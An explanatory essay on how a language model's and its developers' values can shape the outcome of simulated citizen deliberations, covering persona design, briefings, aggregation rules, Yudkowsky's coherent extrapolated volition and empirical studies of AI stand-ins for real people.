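# Whose values come out when a language model simulates deliberation

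## What a simulated deliberation is and where the model can shape it

A simulated deliberation is a discussion in which a language model writes the contributions of some or all of the participants, who may be citizens, interest groups or the facilitator who runs the meeting. It usually ends in a vote, a rating or a joint statement. Some researchers want to use these discussions as a cheap way to preview how the public would judge a policy, and others want to use them to decide how AI systems should behave. Both uses raise the question of whether the conclusion belongs to the people the model speaks for or to the model, and so in part to the company that trained it.

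### Mini-publics and the case for simulating them

The usual template is the mini-public, a small group of ordinary people chosen largely by lot to resemble the wider population. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* describes assemblies, juries and panels of this kind, which meet for at least a full day and often much longer. In the OECD's outline, members hear from experts and stakeholders, weigh the evidence with help from skilled facilitators and draft recommendations in their own words. The public authority then responds to each recommendation and gives its reasons. A deliberative poll is similar, but organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information and moderated discussion, and then survey them again. South Korea held one in 2017 on whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors.

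All this is slow and expensive. A citizens' assembly seats about 100 to 150 people and takes several weekends. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* follows the political scientist James Fishkin in describing the underlying difficulty as a three-way tension between broad participation, serious discussion and political equality, where strengthening one tends to weaken the others. For example, a million people can vote on a question, but it is very hard for them to talk it through as a hundred people can.

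Jan Leike (2023), then at OpenAI, estimated in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* that a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while one of OpenAI's models of the time could simulate dozens of hours of discussion for a dollar. He was thinking of chatbots, which face millions of value questions, such as whether to refuse a request for a racist joke or what to say about abortion, and need at least a provisional answer within minutes. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) describe simulation's appeal to policymakers as a preview of which arguments come up, which groups might line up together and where disagreement persists.

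### How a model comes to speak for someone

Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given the opening of an angry letter to a local newspaper, it will most likely produce the rest of an angry letter. Developers then train it further, with feedback from people or other AI systems, to behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using one of these assistant-tuned models. Safety training is the part of the tuning that teaches the model to avoid harmful or objectionable output.

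Someone has to choose what a language model is tuned towards. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) described earlier work as fitting models to the preferences of a single prototypical user. Someone also has to define what counts as objectionable. According to Leike, OpenAI employees wrote the content policies and trained them into the models, and they often disagreed about the details and about how strict to be. So a handful of people at a company have already influenced how the model talks before anyone asks it to speak as a pensioner in a simulated deliberation.

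The organiser makes the model speak for a particular person by giving it a persona, a description that may include details such as age, political party and life story. If the model has no persona, or only a neutral one, its answer is its default view.

In the simulated policy debates that Jang and colleagues ran, one language model plays all six characters. For each character, the instructions tell the model that it is a South Korean citizen, list its age, sex, region, education, occupation and household, and add a background story. When a character's turn comes, the program sends the model this description, the issue, the two positions on offer and everything the group has said so far, and asks for two to four sentences. Before the debate and after each round, the program also asks privately which position the character is closer to. Each character speaks once in each of three rounds, so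 the model writes eighteen speeches. The characters differ only in their persona descriptions and in the earlier speeches attributed to them.

### One deliberation, step by step

Suppose a town council wants to know how residents would judge a plan to turn an empty library two streets from a primary school into a forty-bed night shelter for homeless people. The council can't afford an assembly, so an official sets up a simulated one with six seats.

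The model can shape a simulated deliberation by choosing who takes part. The official could draw six profiles from census data, or could just type "six residents with diverse views" and let the model decide what diversity means. The model might offer a nurse, a shopkeeper, a student, a parent, a retired bus driver and a charity worker. This group looks like a cross-section but may include nobody who thinks the town should spend nothing on the homeless, and nobody who has slept rough. In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) present a working tool for policymakers in which the model can propose the relevant demographic divisions and the value system behind each persona, or the user can supply them. They warn that no later step can recover a missing voice. Someone must also decide how many participants hold each view. Three supporters and three opponents make for a fair debate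 but misrepresent a town that splits 70 to 30.

**Writing the personas.** "Retired bus driver, 71, lives alone" contains nothing about shelters, so any opinion this man gives on them is the model's guess about retired bus drivers. The less detail the description gives, the more the model has to guess. It can caricature a group by exaggerating the traits that set it apart, or flatten it by making its members more alike than they really are. Leike thought demographic labels were a poor guide because people who share them disagree, and suggested one or two pages on each person's upbringing, political leanings and firm moral beliefs. That helps if a real bus driver writes the pages, but pages written by the model are still a guess, in a longer and more convincing form.

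**Writing the briefing.** Participants need facts such as what the shelter costs, how many people sleep outside in January, what happened to crime near shelters elsewhere, and what the head teacher fears. Someone must choose and order them. For their simulation of the Korean reactor poll, Jang and colleagues wrote a summary of each side's case themselves, kept the two nearly equal in length (339 and 342 Korean characters) and randomised which one each participant read first. An official in a hurry would probably have the model write the briefing. The University of Bath's *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions* considers using language models to write briefing materials even for assemblies of real people. A model that writes the briefing selects which facts are relevant and which claims to present as settled or as one side's opinion. Beginning the sentence about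 crime near shelters with "Research shows", for example, would weaken the bus driver's case before the discussion starts.

**Speaking.** The model's influence is easiest to see when the characters speak. The model chooses each character's reasons, how forcefully the character argues, and whether the character gives way. The persona may specify that the bus driver opposes the shelter, but it rarely specifies what would change his mind, so the model decides that too. Safety training could matter here. A real opponent might say something ugly about the people who would sleep in the shelter, and a model trained to avoid such remarks might tone him down or have him apologise a turn later.

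**Facilitating.** The simplest designs have no facilitator, only a random speaking order and a fixed number of rounds. When a model facilitates, it decides which thread to pursue and when the group has heard enough. Its questions can also treat an open issue as settled. For example, "What opening hours could everyone live with?" presupposes that the shelter will open. *KITA AI* instead handles disagreement with a formal rule that an objection must quote the argument it attacks and counts as conceded if nobody answers it. People wrote that rule, but the model still determines which objections are raised and which go unanswered, because it writes what the characters say.

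**Summarising.** The council will read a one-page summary, not the transcript. "Residents broadly supported the shelter, subject to conditions" and "two of six residents opposed it, and nobody answered their point about the school" could both describe the same meeting. To address this, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues let the tool produce several reports from one transcript, each based on a different value system, with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as one option. A single summary from a model with no further instructions also reflects a value system, but an unstated one.

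**Aggregating.** Finally, six opinions have to become one result. Leike considered three methods: discussion until the participants reach a compromise, an ordinary vote, and quadratic voting, which lets people cast extra votes on decisions they care about, with each extra vote taking more credits than the last. The method can reverse the outcome. Say four characters mildly favour the shelter and two, who live next door, strongly oppose it. An ordinary vote passes it 4 to 2. Under quadratic voting, each character gets 16 credits to spread over this and other decisions, and casting *n* votes takes *n*² credits. The four supporters use one credit each, for a total of four votes. The two neighbours use all their credits to cast four votes each, and the shelter fails 8 to 4. The council can and should choose the rule, but under quadratic voting the result depends on how strongly the neighbours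 feel, and the model made up the neighbours. If the council instead asks for a joint statement without setting a rule, the model also determines what counts as agreement.

With enough work, an organiser can close most of these entry points by using real profiles, a briefing written by people, a fixed speaking order and a voting rule announced in advance. The model can still shape the speaking step as long as it writes the speeches. Replacing some or all of the simulated participants with real people changes that step, though a model may still facilitate or summarise.

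### The imprint

The model's imprint is the part of the result that comes from the model's dispositions, rather than from the people it speaks for or the procedure. For example, we could run the meeting again with a different model but keep the six residents, the text of their personas, the briefing, the instructions and the voting rule exactly the same. If the shelter passed 5 to 1 before and now fails 2 to 4, the difference can't come from the residents or the rules, because neither changed.

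The thought experiment has to compare many meetings with each model, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and a single pair of meetings proves little. The organiser also has to decide what changing "only the model" includes. If the old model wrote the personas and the briefing, keeping those texts fixed isolates the new model's effect on what participants say, but leaves the old model's earlier choices in place. Letting the new model rewrite them tests the whole pipeline. A model can also shape the outcome without favouring any position. For example, a model with no leaning on shelters but a tendency to make people agree politely with the previous speaker would give an advantage to whoever spoke first.

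A bigger problem is that the swap reveals only where models differ. Suppose both models pass the shelter 5 to 1, and so do three others, while the real town would split down the middle. The swap would find no difference, even though all five models pushed the result the same way. Shared bias is a realistic worry because, as Flechtner (2026) points out in *The Deliberative Deficit*, developers train their models on overlapping text, so the models start out much more alike than randomly selected people do. Similar methods of assistant tuning could make them even more alike. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they represent the public accurately. Detecting a shared bias requires a human baseline, meaning data from real people who faced the same question or went through the same procedure, and a council usually turns to simulation because it has no such data.

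### Four views, and where they part

The oldest of the four views predates language models. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that an AI do what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. It also held that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, even though the starting conditions they choose have a large effect. Leike is optimistic about representation and holds that a model that learns from records of real people deliberating could serve as a cheap approximation of a public, if people keep checking it. Flechtner argues that a simulated democracy differs from a real one "not in fidelity but in kind", because its speakers never bring the diversity of perspectives that gives deliberation its value. The fourth view accepts that the developer's values come through and defends some of that influence as a legitimate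 filter, much as a good moderator keeps threats and known falsehoods from deciding a meeting.

Much of the quarrel is over facts, and the rest is over what to make of them.

- Do simulated speakers drift toward the model's default view as the discussion goes on? If they do, and real people don't move the same way, the optimist's case is in trouble however good the personas are.
- Does safety training silence some positions, or only the ruder ways of expressing them?
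- Would a base model do better? It has had no lessons in being an agreeable assistant, but it has also had less practice at following instructions.
- When real people fill the seats and the model only facilitates, do its values stay out of the result?
- How can anyone measure the imprint when models share biases and human baselines are scarce?
- When is the developer's influence a defect, and when is it a filter worth keeping? Measurement can show how far the model moved the vote on the shelter, but it can't settle whether the bus driver's ugliest argument should have counted.

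## The 2004 version of the worry: the designers of extrapolated volition

When Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in 2004, he was thinking about a future machine far more capable than any person and the handful of programmers who would decide what it should do. His position, the first of the four views, is that the designers of such a system can't avoid influencing the result, so they must keep their influence small. They may stop the process if it goes wrong, but not steer it.

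### What the machine would work out

CEV starts from the gap between what people ask for and what they want. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The machine would make this kind of correction for everybody, on much harder questions. It would model people as they would be if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up farther together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those people's wishes agree.

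In the original sketch, agreement depended on how strong and settled people's wishes were, as well as on how many people held them. A strong and settled wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. By the time Yudkowsky published, such weighting rules were no longer part of the design, but something humanity might choose later. He reasoned that a rule requiring compromise is hard to remove if people have to compromise on removing it.

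Yudkowsky wanted the starting process to contain as little as possible, because its main job is to find out what should replace it. The replacement could be a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. If people's wishes are too scattered for the machine to determine what humanity wants, it should shut down safely rather than guess.

### The programmers' share

Yudkowsky called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to extra votes. To test whether they were taking extra votes anyway, he imagined that al-Qaeda had programmers good enough to build the machine and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. He would want them to ask what all of humanity would wish for on reflection rather than write in their own values, however sincerely they held them, so he followed the same advice himself.

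Programmers who follow it still have influence. He wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Even if the programmers are decent people who base the machine on the whole of humanity, how they do so affects the outcome.

Someone has to decide who counts as humanity. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, includes everyone now alive, on the grounds that this is a simple boundary people could agree on. A commenter on the article doubts this and lists alternatives, such as counting everyone who has ever lived or giving more weight to people with more influence today. The choice among these rules could lead to very different futures, even though none of them specifies a policy.

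The programmers also have to choose between one collective process and a separate process for each person. Yudkowsky chose the collective one because the people in it could later vote to leave individuals alone, whereas separate processes would have no way to redesign the rules between them. He generally preferred starting points that people could undo. But he admitted that if libertarians are right about coercion, he was wrong to design a process that allows any, even temporarily.

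He also didn't know whether different starting definitions would converge or settle at different end points, each the best by its own standard. If they didn't converge, he was content as long as the result was a good place to live. That is a little too relaxed, because people who would have preferred another end point have a reasonable complaint against whoever picked the starting definition, even if they live comfortably.

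### Extrapolating compassion but not hatred

Yudkowsky refuses to let a programmer make the machine carry forward people's compassion but not their hatred when it works out how they would develop, even though few people would object to this seemingly harmless improvement.

His reason is that the judgement "compassion is good and hatred is bad" itself comes from human minds. If people wish they hated less, the machine's result will reflect that, because the process already includes their wish to be better people. On this reasoning, programmers who write the judgement in by hand either duplicate that result or overrule it. He likewise objects to giving wiser and kinder people more weight, because somebody has to define wisdom and kindness, and he thinks programmers who supply the definition are taking over the world by proxy.

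The refusal could do great harm. Yudkowsky imagines a case where only 20% of people care about fairness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He accepts that this could happen but still won't rule it out in advance. Extra rules add complexity and chances for error, and they might exclude something that made more sense than the programmers realised. He says that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, at least three would be wrong.

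Anyone who defends a developer's influence as a legitimate filter will disagree with him here, since a ban on torture hardly looks like a power grab. Arbital's version also makes some concession to this view. It puts the result for everyone to an up-or-down vote based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the vote fails, the machine tries again without the parts of people that would use unchecked power with no concern for others. This fallback comes close to extrapolating compassion without hatred, and the veto gives contributors a say that other people lack.

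### The Last Judge and the limit of three tries

Before the machine acts, a person Yudkowsky calls the Last Judge might look at the planned outcome and either approve it or stop it. The answer carries at most one bit of information, and the judge can't ask for amendments. The programmers may also halt the project at any point before the final start, but they may not adjust a running process to suit themselves.

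He had a historical reason for allowing so little. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have welcomed the end of slavery and recoiled from interracial marriage. Given control over the outcome, that person would have "corrected" the future. Arbital makes the same point with ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence, look at the future and are horrified by its lack of glorious deaths in battle. But refusing to look is also dangerous, because a faulty process could kill everyone. One suggestion on Arbital is to put the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn only that the judge refused.

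An off switch turns into a steering wheel if the programmers can use it often enough. After each refusal they could try another definition, and keep going until they liked the result. Yudkowsky called this gerrymandering and thought three tries should be the limit. Picking one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits, so three tries give the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Sixteen tries would give them log₂ 16, or 4 bits. (The power to reject all three adds a fourth possible outcome, which would raise the maximum to 2 bits.)

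The same arithmetic applies to the town council and its night shelter. Suppose the simulated meeting approves the shelter in one run out of sixteen, and the official wants it approved. A single run gives the official about a 6% chance of approval. If the official can repeat the meeting with the same personas, briefing and voting rule, and publish any one result, the chance rises to about 18% with three runs and about 64% with sixteen.

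The bit count doesn't reflect who wrote the list of options. Yudkowsky suggests that if the first attempt at CEV fails, designers could extrapolate an idealised human with a push toward altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of exceptionally nice people. Choosing among three options takes only 1.6 bits, but these two would contain the kind of tilt he refused to build into the first attempt. His limit restricts what designers can do after seeing the result much more than what they build in beforehand.

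### The objection to ideal advisors

Philosophers had long debated a close relative of CEV, ideal-advisor theories, which hold that what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of you would advise you to pursue. This advice can differ from what the informed version wants for itself. In an example from a LessWrong essay co-written by crazy88, someone who wants to see a film should look up the session times. Their fully informed self already knows the times and has no desire to look them up, but would still advise doing it. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, place CEV in the same family of theories.

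Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. The essay by crazy88 sets out four objections from that paper. First, a person's outlook changes over time, so they have many ideal versions, who may disagree, and picking one seems arbitrary. The second and third objections concern lives that can be judged only by living them. An advisor would have to live each one, forget it before starting the next, and finally recover all the memories together. Sobel doubted that the advisor could then judge the lives fairly, and separately doubted that they would stay sane. Fourth, an advisor used to near-perfection might decide that someone as limited as you would be better off dead.

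Connie Rosati criticized the same theories in 1995. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, the advisor may need emotional capacities that the real person lacks. For example, someone without empathy might freely point out their friends' faults. Their advisor would need empathy to understand how much this hurts, but the person may not care what an empathetic version of themselves wants. Rosati also doubted that one personality could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity and still prefer one of them. Norlin thought she had raised difficult problems without proving that such an advisor is impossible. He also noted that her arguments apply to theories that require complete information, and may not apply to those that require only what the person is capable of knowing.

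A programmer would have to settle each of these puzzles, including which of your future selves to consult and whether the idealised you should have empathy that you lack. Adding empathy probably favours considerate lives, while leaving it out favours blunt ones. The programmer therefore makes value judgements in describing the idealised person, before the machine consults anybody. Sympathisers with CEV largely accept this difficulty. Arbital describes even terms like "know more" as apparently value-laden, and Muehlhauser and Helm leave open which method of extrapolation to use and why. They thought the clause about having "grown up farther together" looked especially vulnerable.

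Another philosopher, David Enoch, raised a related doubt, asking whether theorists have any reason to idealise except to get the answers they already favour. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to show. Idealising lacks that justification if an answer about your good is correct only because your idealised self wants it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replied that the purpose of idealising is innocent: it gives people an accurate understanding of their options. Someone comparing ice creams can cleanse their palate between flavours without knowing which they will prefer. Besides, anyone who wanted to rig the answer would be unlikely to choose a method whose results are so hard to predict.

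This is a good defence of "if we knew more", but it is less help with "if we were more the people we wished we were", which changes the person tasting the ice cream as well as what they know about it. A reason to include that clause is Rosati's complaint that full-information theories identify people with their current motives and ignore their ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds by treating those ideals as part of a person's motivation. CEV does something similar, but then someone has to decide how much weight an ideal gets when it conflicts with everything else the person wants.

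### Can the process correct its own start?

One reply is that CEV is meant to do less than the philosophers' theories. According to crazy88's essay, it offers a way to find out roughly what people value, without defining value, so it can tolerate errors that would refute a definition. The essay also considers replacing the single advisor with a parliament, in which many simulated versions of one person vote and trade with one another. This avoids at least three of Sobel's four objections, though perhaps not the one about being better off dead. But somebody has to choose the members, much as the council official had to choose six residents. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, a random draw might produce a parliament of insane members.

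Yudkowsky replies that the process may revise its starting point. The programmers don't have to get the definition exactly right, because people who knew more could choose a better one and the machine would adopt it. To define wisdom, he starts by asking which definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, adopts that one, and then asks again. He can't start by asking which definition you would choose if you were wiser, because that question relies on the word he is trying to define.

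Repeating a procedure can fix some errors and preserve others. For example, one way to find a number whose square is 2 is to start with a guess *x* and repeatedly replace it with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. Starting from 1, the guesses are 1.5, 1.417, 1.414. Starting from 100 gives the same answer after a few more rounds. The procedure corrects the size of the first guess but not its sign, so starting from −1 leads to −1.414, whose square is also 2.

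Extrapolated values might depend on the traits the idealised people start with. If they start with extra empathy, they could come to approve of extra empathy, and the same could happen with detachment. Each round would then confirm the one before. Different starting points might also lead to the same values, but nobody has run the process to find out.

So self-revision answers part of the objection. The process can eventually correct a programmer's mistake if people who started where the process starts would come to see it as a mistake. But the starting point isn't neutral, and Yudkowsky didn't claim it was: "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." His case depends on the programmers' influence being small and not aimed at any particular result.

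### A start that mentions no parties

In 2004 it was easier to believe that the programmers' influence would not be aimed at any particular outcome. Yudkowsky expected them to choose between mathematical viewpoints, optimisation targets, reinforcement criteria and training games. He wrote that the starting process "won't mention Democrats or Republicans". A choice between two ways of modelling a mind might still make one future more likely than another, but the programmers would have trouble knowing which one, so they would have little reason to fight over the choice.

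Leike presented his simulated mini-publics as a step towards CEV, but the language model that would run them has learned from text full of party politics, and it often leans one way by default on taxes, policing or immigration. Such opinions can get in through reinforcement criteria, which Yudkowsky counted among the technical choices. Assistant tuning often relies on choices between two of the model's answers. Each choice can carry up to one bit, and developers use many thousands of them. Most have little to do with politics, and the total isn't directly comparable with 1.6 bits of influence over humanity's future. Still, the developers repeatedly look at what the system produces and push it toward what they prefer, which is the kind of steering Yudkowsky wanted to forbid. The model may therefore already lean for or against the retired bus driver's party when an official asks it to speak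 for him.

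## The view that a simulated public can represent a real one

Optimists about simulated publics see a language model's bias as an ordinary engineering error. If a model leans against the retired bus driver's party, an obvious remedy is to train it on what real people said instead of asking it to guess what bus drivers think. In the optimists' view, this training can reduce the bias, and regular comparisons with real people can show how much remains.

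### Leike's proposal

Leike set out a complete plan of this kind in March 2023. He distinguished fitting an AI system to one person's preferences from deciding what it should do for everyone, which sometimes means overruling a user. He feared that commercial incentives would determine the decisions that apply to everyone if nobody set up a better process. He thought people should always take part in important decisions, and he didn't want simulation to replace real mini-publics. But an assembly that writes principles for a chatbot can't also judge every training example to which the company applies them, so he wanted simulation to do that.

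He imagined a button next to each ChatGPT answer that users could press if they objected to the answer. This would start a simulated mini-public to debate whether the answer was appropriate, and the user could read the debate or join in. If the group sided with the user, the case could go to human reviewers and from there into the chatbot's training.

Building a simulated public takes four steps. In the first, hired staff search chatbot conversations for value questions, such as politically sensitive topics and grey areas in the content policy, leaving out maths and matters of fact. In the second, people from varied backgrounds deliberate on these questions while the developers record them. AI assistants do the research, write a briefing that is as neutral as possible and may also facilitate the discussion, so that participants can concentrate on what they value. Each participant also writes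 one or two pages of personal background.

In the third step, developers fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on specialised examples, until it can imitate each participant's side of the discussion when given that participant's background. The training data would include many real people who did or didn't change their minds, so predicting what might persuade the bus driver would involve less guesswork. In the last step, copies of the model with different backgrounds debate a new question, and the program combines their conclusions. Running the debate again with other participants shows how much the answer depends on who took part.

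Leike considered three measures of success. The first is how well the model predicts the words of people whose records the developers left out of training, but this accuracy mostly reflects choices of phrasing. The second is how well the recorded participants say the model represents their values and reasoning. The third, which he thought closest to what matters, is whether a simulated mini-public reaches the same decision as a real one. It is also the most expensive, because every comparison needs a real mini-public.

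He wanted comparisons with real people to continue after launch, since a model can go badly wrong on questions unlike those in its training. The more comparisons a company can afford, the more tightly they limit the error. If it picked 20 value questions at random, put each to a real mini-public, and the simulation reached the same decision every time, it could be 95% confident that the simulation gets fewer than about 14% of such questions wrong. Bringing that down to 1% would take about 300 mini-publics without a single mismatch. At $200,000 each, they would cost $60 million, which a large AI company could afford but a town council couldn't. Even a perfect simulation would probably fail this test, because two real mini-publics would sometimes disagree with each other.

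The checks also work only if the backgrounds belong to real people who can come in and deliberate. But another benefit Leike claimed was that a simulation could include people no recruiter would find, such as an Asian transgender man, born in Sweden in the 1950s, who likes Greg Egan's books. If no such man exists, nobody can check what the model says on his behalf.

### The drawbacks Leike listed

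Leike acknowledged several weaknesses. Language models pick up harmful stereotypes from their original training, and he expected removing them to take a lot of work. He thought it technically hard to make simulated participants learn about a new topic and change their minds as people do, and he expected poor results on very unusual views. The few people whose deliberations the developers record would also have far more influence than everyone else.

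Models have improved a lot since 2023, and better data might fix much of this, but accountability would still be a problem even if every simulated citizen were a perfect copy of a real one. If a simulated mini-public makes a bad decision, anyone can read the transcript and engineers can adjust the system, but Leike conceded that there is nobody to blame.

Leike also admitted a tension between cooperation and accuracy. Developers could make simulated people more willing than real ones to sit down with groups they dislike and work towards a compromise. He counted this as an advantage, but accepted that it makes them less faithful to the people they represent. In the shelter debate, the simulated versions of two neighbours who would have walked out might stay and accept a curfew. The council would then have a compromise that suits people more patient than its residents. This deliberate imprint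 might be useful if the council only wants ideas for a compromise, but it is a serious fault if the council reports that residents agreed.

Making simulated people better informed raises a similar problem, because education tends to change people's values. Leike's plan is more cautious here than CEV because it involves recording new deliberations only after real people change their minds. This limits moral progress to human speed but keeps the model based on views that somebody holds.

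In *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander objects that the method could bind the whole future to the opinions of a dozen ordinary people from 2025, who might not agree to let anyone update those opinions. Under Leike's plan, the developers could record a new group without the old one's approval, but they would then decide when to do so and whom to invite. Alexander also asks what a company would do if its jury didn't want the AI to respect trans people's pronouns, and whether it would handpick a jury to get the result it wanted. Accurate simulation would not prevent this, because it would also accurately reproduce the views of a handpicked jury.

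### Training a model to stand in for someone

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested part of such a system. It used records of 2,290 people in the UK who had discussed divisive political questions online in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion. A language model called the Habermas Machine then drafted a statement that the group might agree on, each person wrote a critique of the draft, and the model revised it. The participants never saw one another's opinions or critiques.

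The researchers trained two models, one about thirty times larger than the other, to write the critiques. Each model received the question, the participant's opinion and the draft statement. The training data included neither the 462 people nor the questions used in the test.

A good representative, on their definition, doesn't have to use the same words as the person. The group has to end up with an outcome that its members value as much as the one they would have reached themselves. Let π stand for how the real group behaves, π′ for how the group behaves with simulated members, and τ for the procedure that turns their contributions into an outcome. If Q gives the value of the outcome to each participant, the error is the largest difference, over all the procedures and value measures under consideration, between

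E[Q(outcome) | π, τ] and E[Q(outcome) | π′, τ],

where E means the average over many runs. Taking the largest difference makes this a demanding standard, since a representative that works well under one voting rule may fail under another. The experiment was much less demanding, with one procedure and one measure of value.

The final statements scored much worse on predicted agreement when the models writing the critiques had not been fine-tuned. With fine-tuned models, the scores fell little or not at all, even when a model replaced every member of the group.

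One participant, commenting on a wealth tax, accepted the tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. Before training, the larger model simulated an opponent who questioned why there should be a tax at all. After training, it simulated a supporter who gave the same warning as the participant. The smaller trained model simulated a supporter who just agreed and praised the draft for capturing the nuances. However, the participant introduced the warning with "as I said earlier", so it was probably in the opinion given to the model. In that case, the larger model only had to repeat the objection, which is much easier than predicting one that a participant has never stated.

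The measure of success was also indirect. A small language model predicted how much each participant would agree with the final statement, and no participant judged whether the critiques represented them. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the strongest test of a representative.

In a separate comparison judged by another language model, replacing only one person's critique made little difference, even when the replacement was poor. The researchers think this is because the Habermas Machine tends to disregard outlying critiques. Such a procedure makes bad representatives look harmless, and it would presumably also disregard an accurate representative of someone with unusual views. The researchers recommend using their models to test procedures before real people use them, and say the models shouldn't take over human responsibility for decisions.

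### What a two-hour interview adds

Leike's plan also depends on whether a model can infer someone's views from their background. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer with a synthetic voice talked to each of them for about two hours. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, took a personality test, played economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

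The repeat gives a fair standard, because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. In the original 2024 results, simulations based on the interviews matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own earlier answers. By the count in *Identity from the Outside* (2026), simulations with only demographic details reached about 70%. Park's team revised the study in November 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and these are the raw rates of agreement:

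| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person's survey answers |
|---|---|
| Model given demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model given the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Open-weight model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The optimists' best evidence is a further test with 200 of the participants, which also bears most directly on the imprint. The researchers had the model answer with no information about the person, which gives its default view. With only demographic details, the simulation matched the default view 75% of the time and the actual person 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, it matched the default view 64% of the time and the person 73%. The simulation was therefore closer to the person than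 to the model's default view only when the persona was detailed.

Leike's guess of one or two pages looks about right too. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, cutting the average from about 6,500 words to roughly 1,300, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But descriptions that participants wrote of themselves worked less well than interviews, and simulations based on them leaned towards demographic stereotypes. It may be better to interview people than to ask them to write about themselves.

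On questions related to ideology, the richest simulations had almost no average lean towards liberal or conservative answers. But Pew Research Center reports that in the wider research, AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

A simulation can get individuals mostly right and still misrepresent the public. Park's team measured eight distortions across the whole sample, and the interviews and survey answers typically closed about half the gap between demographic simulations and real people. Simulated opinions still varied less than real ones, a distortion called flattening. They also followed political ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the participants. The extra information didn't help in the economic games.

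The five experiments are more worrying for anyone who wants to simulate deliberation. Each changed what participants saw and measured how they responded. Even the richest simulations exaggerated these effects, typically by a factor of about five. People in a deliberation also respond to what they are shown, such as a briefing or a good argument, so a simulated public might overstate how much deliberation would change minds. Five experiments on other subjects aren't enough to establish this, but they are a good reason to check.

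Three of the study's researchers later founded a company that develops simulations of people. They designed the study and collected the data before founding it, but the revisions came afterwards.

Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They tested "digital twins", which are models given detailed information about a particular person, and found them only modestly more accurate than the same model without that information. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was 0.20.

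Part of the contrast with the 85% figure could come from the choice of measure. If nine people in ten favour a policy, a model that answers "yes" for everybody will be right 90% of the time without identifying anyone who disagrees. Uniform answers like these do nothing to raise a correlation. Still, Park's comparison with the default view suggests that the richest simulations captured something about individuals. With thin personas, Park and colleagues also reproduced some of the distortions that Peng and colleagues reported, and they reversed them by using the interviews and survey answers.

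Fine-tuning on human data also seems to help elsewhere. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites SOCRATES, a model fine-tuned on individual responses to experiments. SOCRATES matched the spread of answers in new studies 26% better than its base model did.

None of these studies of individuals tested a conversation, and *Identity from the Outside* notes that the 85% figure also covers only recorded answers and tasks. When Jang and colleagues simulated participants in the Korean reactor poll using real respondents' records, the simulations matched neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later changes. Leike might fairly reply that nobody had trained those simulated participants on deliberation. Jarrett's team did train a model on deliberation, but only for written critiques by people whose opinions the model already had. The optimists have good evidence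 that human data reduces the model's imprint on survey answers, but much less evidence that it does so in a discussion.

### Filling an empty chair

A more modest use of simulation needs much less accuracy. Simulated participants can help real people prepare for a deliberation, or raise points nobody in the room has thought of, while the real people still make the decision. If a simulated neighbour makes a silly objection to the night shelter, the residents can ignore it. A trainee facilitator could practise on a simulated quarrel, then rerun it and intervene earlier. In an emergency, an official could take a simulated debate to community groups within days and ask them to point out its mistakes.

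In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) used a language model to play absent people at a three-day student assembly on making a university campus more sustainable. The 19 delegates had volunteered, and most already cared about the subject. The assembly had no university staff and few people who might resent paying for green policies. Students at an earlier assembly had tried to play absent people themselves and struggled to do it convincingly.

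Delegates spent half an hour in small groups, drafting questions for a panel of experts while the software transcribed their discussion. The language model GPT-4o then used the transcript to invent three personas whose views were missing. Its instructions required at least one persona with little interest in sustainability, and reactions that were not too polite or positive. The delegates picked a persona, read its objections and what it thought the group had overlooked, and discussed whether to take these points into account. The software could also suggest a question for the panel on the persona's behalf.

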